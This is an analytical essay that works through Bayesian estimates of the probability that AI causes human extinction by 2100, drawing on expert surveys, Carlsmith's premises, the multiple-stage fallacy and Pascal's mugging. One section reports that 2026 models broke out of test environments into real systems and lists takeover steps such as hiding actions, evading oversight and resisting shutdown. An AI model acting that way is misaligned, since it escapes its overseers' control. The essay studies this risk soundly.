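The number of people who agree can be misleading if they all got the idea from the same place. Goedecke writes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many AI researchers have been thinking and writing about this danger since the mid-2000s, and names Yudkowsky as the central early figure. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have long presented their company as the more safety-minded one. People who already fear extinction are probably more likely to apply for a job preventing it, so their fear may be the reason they work there rather than a result of the work.

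Suppose we give extinction a 1% chance, and ten researchers then say they are worried, each opinion having a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they reached their views independently, the combined ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the probability rises to 37%. If they are all repeating one argument from the same book, the combined ratio is still 1.5, and the probability rises only to 1.5%. Anthropic's staff are somewhere in between, because they share an outlook but also do their own experiments.

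The size of the audience is even weaker evidence. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen in September because anger about data centres had grown. He also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views is almost no evidence of whether Coxon is right.

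Christiano's warning should count for more than another endorsement from someone who has always agreed with Yudkowsky, because it reflects a change of mind. He had worked on AI safety for years, so a shared outlook can explain why he worried about AI at all. It does not so easily explain why he became more worried in 2026, after long expecting a gradual and manageable transition. But he gave the warning in a social media post, and it would count for more if he set out the evidence that changed his mind, since Allan Mazur found that warnings were most often true when they came from ordinary scientific research.

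Marcus, one of the critics, said in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021) that people should stop putting all their attention on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, because they were not the right route to general intelligence. Benchmark results since then are a reason to trust him less about how soon AI will gain new abilities. But he also doubted that such models would ever be trustworthy, and nothing that happened in 2026 has refuted that. If he is right about that, there is more reason to be concerned about powerful models.

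### What has been tested

Several things that once sounded like science fiction have now been observed, and the clearest evidence is about what AI models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

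There is also evidence that models sometimes do things their makers did not authorise. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced within about a week of each other that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

Critics and insiders read these incidents differently. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who notes that the OpenAI test ran without the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Mitchell's account is a good reason not to describe the model as an unstoppable villain. But people who warn about AI expect engineers to make such mistakes, and a safeguard that works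 only when somebody is paying attention will sometimes fail. The incident shows that a capable model may take a harmful opportunity that people leave open, but not that it could defeat people who were trying to stop it.

The later steps of the argument remain untested. No AI system has yet improved itself, without human help, into something its makers could no longer understand, and none has held out against a determined attempt to shut it down. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by scientists from many countries, concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. METR's results suggest that AI systems are quickly getting better at long-term planning, so the report's conclusion may soon be out of date.

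Progress in AI capabilities can raise an estimate of extinction risk only so far. Suppose someone thought very capable AI had a 25% chance of arriving and, if it arrived, a 2% chance of killing everyone, for a total risk of 0.5%. Becoming certain that such AI will arrive would raise the total to 2%. Further evidence of capability, such as medals in mathematics competitions, should not raise it more unless the way AI becomes capable is also evidence of how it will behave. Evidence about deception or resistance to shutdown would bear directly on the 2%.

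The evidence has also changed what people find absurd. In 2022 many forecasters doubted that AI would soon do advanced mathematics. By 2026 even Marcus assumed that superintelligence would presumably arrive eventually, and ridiculed the idea that it would kill everyone within a few years. Disbelief has moved from the steps that researchers have tested to the ones they have not. The untested steps may still prove false, and each needs its own evidence. But anyone who dismissed the whole argument in 2022 because thinking machines sounded silly now needs a different reason.

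### Were earlier warnings false alarms?

Some critics think AI safety advocates already have a record of failed warnings. The journalist Kevin Roose has said they have "a crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing new systems and the world hasn't ended. If advocates had predicted that earlier models would cause a disaster, the absence of one would be a good reason to trust them less.

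Such predictions are surprisingly hard to find. The most common example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019, but the company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the letter contained no prediction of a catastrophe by a particular date. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so we cannot call his forecast wrong before 2043.

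A request on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had failed also produced no clear case. The test was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the post and many of them already took the danger seriously. It did turn up some poor judgment. In 2023 an organisation called The Future Society proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, because it thought they could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released Llama 2, which was above the lower limit, and nothing terrible had happened. One reply also accused the protest group StopAI of claiming that any model above that limit risked causing extinction, then removing the claim from its website. If the accusation is true, this is the closest example to a real false alarm.

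People can propose regulating a model without predicting that it will do harm, just as they can ask for a fire inspection without expecting a fire. But warnings with no date or stated level of ability can never be wrong, and the lack of failed predictions means little if few people made predictions that could fail.

In *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, December 2024), Scott Alexander explains why repeated warnings can look worse than they are. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that "this may happen now" is not a failed prediction just because it did not happen this time.

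Suppose the doctor is 80% sure that the drug has a lethal dose somewhere below 1,000 mg, and thinks it equally likely to be anywhere in that range. After the patient survives 500 mg, the probability that there is such a dose falls from 80% to 67%. The patient is right that survival is evidence against the doctor, but adding another 250 mg is now more dangerous than taking the first 250 mg was. The chance of reaching the lethal dose has risen from 20% to 33%, because the remaining 67% is spread over 500 mg instead of 1,000 mg.

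The doctor cannot keep saying this forever. If the patient survives 900 mg, the probability of a lethal dose below 1,000 mg falls to 29%. A doctor who then raises the limit to 2,000 mg, and later to 5,000 mg, without a new reason is protecting the theory from the evidence. Alexander's argument therefore works only for people who said in advance roughly where they expected the danger to be.

Each harmless dose of the drug makes it a little less likely that the drug is poisonous, but a weak AI model may be harmless only because it is weak. So humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. It counts heavily against anyone who said that Llama 2 would kill us, but hardly at all against Hubinger, who says that current models pose little risk.

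## Working through an estimate step by step

This section combines base rates, expert opinion and a sense of absurdity into one estimate. The claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is a good example because estimates of its probability range from almost zero to more than a half. The priors below come from reference classes described earlier. The likelihood ratios are illustrative guesses, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

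### Fixing the claim

Estimates that sound alike often have different deadlines and assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within ten years beside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. We can't average these figures because of those differences.

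Surveys have the same problem. A widely quoted question from 2023 asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so respondents had to include outcomes in which humanity survives but loses power.

Here the claim is true if nobody is alive at the end of 2100 and this would not have happened without AI. It covers extinction caused by a person who uses AI to design a disease, as well as by a machine acting on its own. It excludes futures in which machines take control but people survive. It does not assume that progress is fast or that governments do nothing.

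### From two priors to an estimate

The low prior is the estimate for biological terrorism, from the class of known extinction risks. That estimate is 0.056% over fifty years, which becomes 0.08%, or roughly 0.1%, by the end of 2100. The high prior is the 5% that Freitas-Groff got from nine categories of threatening invention. It covers the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, so it fits our claim only if such AI arrives by about 2050.

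Next, we list the reasons the claim seems absurd and remove any that the prior already includes:

- **No technology has ever caused extinction.** Both priors include this, so we drop it.
- **Killing every human being would be extremely hard.** The low prior includes this, because a disease would face the same difficulty. The high prior doesn't, because its formula starts from an even chance that a threatening invention kills everyone. We give it a ratio of 0.4 on the high route only.
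- **It sounds like science fiction or prophecy.** This only offsets the idea's popularity, which neither prior used, so we drop it.
- **Machines that turn on their makers sound silly.** Neither prior includes this. Most ways of sorting the historical warnings gave ratios between 0.56 and 4, which were probably too high, so we use 0.5.

Next we consider the arguments. Researchers have confirmed some early steps, such as rapid progress and models that break out of tests, but the later steps remain untested. Suppose this mix of confirmed and untested steps is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Part of that ratio offsets the previous one, because someone who has read about the escapes has less reason to trust a feeling that machines never do such things.

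We consider expert opinion last. Much of it repeats arguments we have just counted, so we add only the experts' inside knowledge and judgment. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, but the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, so we use a modest ratio of 1.5 for all of them together.

| Step | Low route | High route |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.1% | 5% |
| Difficulty of killing everyone | already in the prior | × 0.4, giving 2.1% |
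| Machines turning on their makers sound silly | × 0.5, giving 0.05% | × 0.5, giving 1.0% |
| Arguments | × 3, giving 0.15% | × 3, giving 3.1% |
| Expert opinion | × 1.5, giving 0.22% | × 1.5, giving 4.5% |

(The ratios multiply the odds, not the percentages.)

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question gave a median of 5%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls of experts. We have already counted the experts, so the models' agreement should get a ratio close to 1. Treating the models as independent witnesses would multiply the odds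 by 11, even with a ratio of only 1.01 for each.

People in a group can also agree because of how the group formed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event put the risk at around 50% beforehand. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so their answers are weak evidence too.

### Allowing for mistakes

Any of these steps could be wrong, so we use the formula for argument error to include what we would believe if they were. The most likely serious mistake is choosing the wrong reference class. Suppose each route has a 20% chance of doing so, and that the other route is right when it does. The low estimate becomes 0.8 × 0.22% + 0.2 × 4.5%, or 1.1%, and the high one becomes 0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 0.22%, or 3.6%. The correction multiplies the low estimate by about five and lowers the high one by about a fifth.

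These results fall close to the tournament forecasts, but that doesn't confirm them, since anyone choosing ratios in 2026 has probably seen those forecasts. It is more useful to see how the high route's 4.5% responds when we change one choice at a time:

| Choice | Settings compared | Estimates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | known extinction risks or threatening inventions | 0.22% or 4.5% | 20 times |
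| Ratio for the arguments | 1 or 10 | 1.6% or 13.6% | 9 times |
| Ratio for machines sounding silly | 0.2 or 1 | 1.9% or 8.7% | 5 times |
| Ratio for expert opinion | 1 or 3 | 3.1% or 8.7% | 3 times |
| Chance of having the wrong class | 50% or 0% | 2.4% or 4.5% | 2 times |

The reference class matters most to the estimate, followed by the arguments and then the sense of absurdity. A sceptic who wants to defend a very low figure therefore has to defend a reference class rather than mock the claim.

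### Carlsmith's six premises

Another method is to break the claim into premises and estimate the probability of each. The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. It estimates the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070, which includes permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, so its result isn't directly comparable with ours.

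The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. The worry is that power could help such a system reach almost any goal. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters. Carlsmith gives their answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

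| By 2070: | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
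| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith called the 5% estimate unstable. It moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he used low or high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. In November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* of a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future. He didn't say by when, so we can't tell how far his estimate for 2070 had moved.

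The superforecasters rated the first three premises as more likely than Carlsmith did, with a combined probability of 42% against his 21%. But they gave the last three a combined probability of only 0.5%, against his 25%. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about whether misbehaving machines would defeat humanity, and whether that would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards the last question as largely ethical and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

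Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate was too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used a three-premise version of the argument. Carlsmith had given the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. They disagreed moderately about when powerful AI would arrive and far more about how hard it would be to make it safe.

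### The dispute over multiplying

Critics call the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

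Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier stages have happened, but it is hard to imagine how much those events would have taught us. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at every stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of those together gives 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is 82%, and it rises towards 90% after that. The actual chance of passing all six is 27%.

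The same thing could happen with AI. If it turns out to be very hard to build systems that don't seek power, we will have learned something about how well people handle such problems, and the later premises should look more likely. A forecaster who pictures today's world at every stage will underestimate the overall probability.

Leaving out other routes to catastrophe also makes the total too low. Carlsmith notes that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false, for example if people built dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He thought such routes might add a percentage point or two. Arbital adds that people tend to avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so a motivated sceptic can push any total towards zero by adding stages.

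The method is worth using, although Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should. A single overall guess can hide the same unlikely steps, and we know only from separate figures that the superforecasters and Carlsmith differ mainly about the last three premises. It is better to multiply the figures and then compare the result with a direct estimate. The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, five times the product of their figures for the premises. Some of that gap may come from multiplying medians, since the result can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual products. The rest suggests that they underestimated how closely the premises are connected, or that they allowed for other routes to catastrophe.

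*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* explains how people who want a high total can make the opposite mistake. Suppose someone lists ten ways AI could kill everyone and gives each a 5% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. But if all ten share a requirement, such as an AI that can defeat every army, and the chance of meeting it is 5%, the total cannot exceed 5%.

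### Ozone in 1974

We can also try the procedure on old warnings, using only what people knew at the time. For ozone, the claim is that continued CFC use will noticeably damage the ozone layer within a century. Someone who compared CFCs with other household products might have started with a probability of 2%, and someone who compared them with long-lasting poisons such as lead and DDT might have started with 20%.

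Nobody had observed a loss, which was one reason for disbelief, but the expected loss was too small to detect, so this gets a likelihood ratio of about 1. The apparent silliness of spray cans harming a planet might get 0.5. The mechanism, most of which chemists could check in a laboratory, might get 10. The two estimates become 9% and 56%. A ratio of 10 for the mechanism is easier to choose now than it was then, but even a ratio of 3 gives 3% and 27%. All four probabilities are high enough to have justified the research and too high to have justified dismissing the claim as science fiction.

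The procedure would have misled people about how severe ozone loss would be. It estimates how likely a claim is to be true as worded, and nobody had claimed that a hole would form over Antarctica. Someone could have reached the right answer about ozone in general and still been unprepared for the hole.

### Polywater in 1969

Frank Donahoe's warning could be right only if polywater was real and spread on contact with ordinary water. A careful reader had reasons to doubt that it was real. *Polywater*, a Canadian government review (Manning, Adams and colleagues, 1972), describes a 1969 experiment in which scientists repeated Boris Deryagin's method and measured only ordinary water. Another scientist suggested that year that the liquid contained silica from the glass. This explanation had a precedent in the case of two brothers who wrote in 1747 about turning water into earth. The chemist Antoine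 Lavoisier later proved that they had only dissolved some glass.

Suppose our reader began with a 1% chance that water has an undiscovered stable form and gave Ellis Lippincott's measurements a likelihood ratio of 5. The probability would rise to about 5%. Deryagin and a British laboratory had also reported the substance, and counting all three reports as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 5, would raise the probability to 56%. But the reports weren't independent. The British group had followed Deryagin's directions, as Distillations recounts, and all three groups relied on tiny samples from narrow tubes, so the same contamination could have misled them all.

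For the second condition, suppose there was a 50% chance that real polywater would spread, and only a 2% chance that the oceans would still be ordinary water if it did. The fact that they are still ordinary water then reduces the probability of spreading from 50% to about 2%. Multiplying this by the earlier 5% puts the danger at about 0.1%.

Here the sense of absurdity had a good basis, and the procedure gives it heavy weight. Expert opinion would have been misleading. J. D. Bernal, one of Britain's most celebrated scientists, told Deryagin that this was "the most important physical-chemical discovery of the century". A reader impressed by that and by three apparent confirmations would have put the danger at 1%, about ten times too high on the evidence available.

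### Why a small probability can justify checking

By Laplace's rule, even a warning that is probably wrong can be worth investigating before anyone acts on it. Suppose a disaster would cost 10,000 units, a ban that prevents it costs 300, and an investigation that settles the matter costs 10. At a probability of 2%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 200, which is less than the 300 an immediate ban would cost. Investigating first and imposing the ban only if the danger is real has an expected cost of 10 + 2% × 300, or 16. With these figures, investigating is better than doing nothing whenever the probability is above about 0.1%.

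Real investigations are rarely this conclusive, and less reliable ones are worth less. An investigation is worth nothing if its result could not change what anyone does, no matter how large the disaster would be.

### Pascal's mugging

This calculation seems to have a loophole. If a 0.1% chance is too small to justify a precaution, someone can always make the precaution seem justified by describing a disaster ten thousand times worse. Yudkowsky raised the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009).

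A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back many times its value the next day. Pascal sensibly replies that the more the mugger promises, the less he believes him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise he makes that night, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is about 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

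Pascal's mistake is to name a single probability for every promise before hearing how large it is. Laplace's answer to the original wager was that a promise becomes less believable as it grows, and Pascal reasoned that way while he and the mugger were talking about money. But if the probability has to shrink as fast as the promise grows, almost no evidence could persuade us of a large enough promise, even if the mugger started doing magic in front of us.

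Other philosophers reply that countless strangers could make equally wild offers, including one who will reward Pascal just as richly for keeping his wallet. If Pascal has no reason to favour one of these possibilities, they cancel out. This reply works well against a bare assertion, but it fails when there is evidence for a particular mechanism, because the evidence favours one possibility over the others.

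A simpler rule is to ignore any probability below a fixed threshold, but a company could then divide a one-in-a-thousand risk into a thousand one-in-a-million risks and ignore them all. We could instead cap how much any outcome counts. Near the cap, though, an enormous increase in deaths would hardly matter.

Calling extinction infinitely bad doesn't help justify action either. Banning AI might also lead to extinction, for instance if we then lacked the technology to stop a future plague. If both choices carry some chance of extinction, multiplying each chance by an infinite loss gives infinity both times, so we still have to compare the probabilities.

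Critics sometimes say that worrying about AI is itself a Pascal's mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* replies that the case for working on such risks is no stranger than the case for voting, where one person also has only a small chance of changing a result that matters to millions. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes this comparison less reassuring by describing a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint and argues, from plausible facts about the long-term future, that even an everyday act has a minute chance of affecting all of humanity.

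Whether the charge is fair depends on whose decision it is. If a government thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, paying for safety tests is more like insuring a house, because 1% is not a minute probability. The case is different if a charity tells a donor that $10 has one chance in 10^20 of saving 10^30 future lives. The donor should ask how anyone worked out that probability, and whether the charity would have claimed to save more lives if 10^30 had not been enough to justify the donation.
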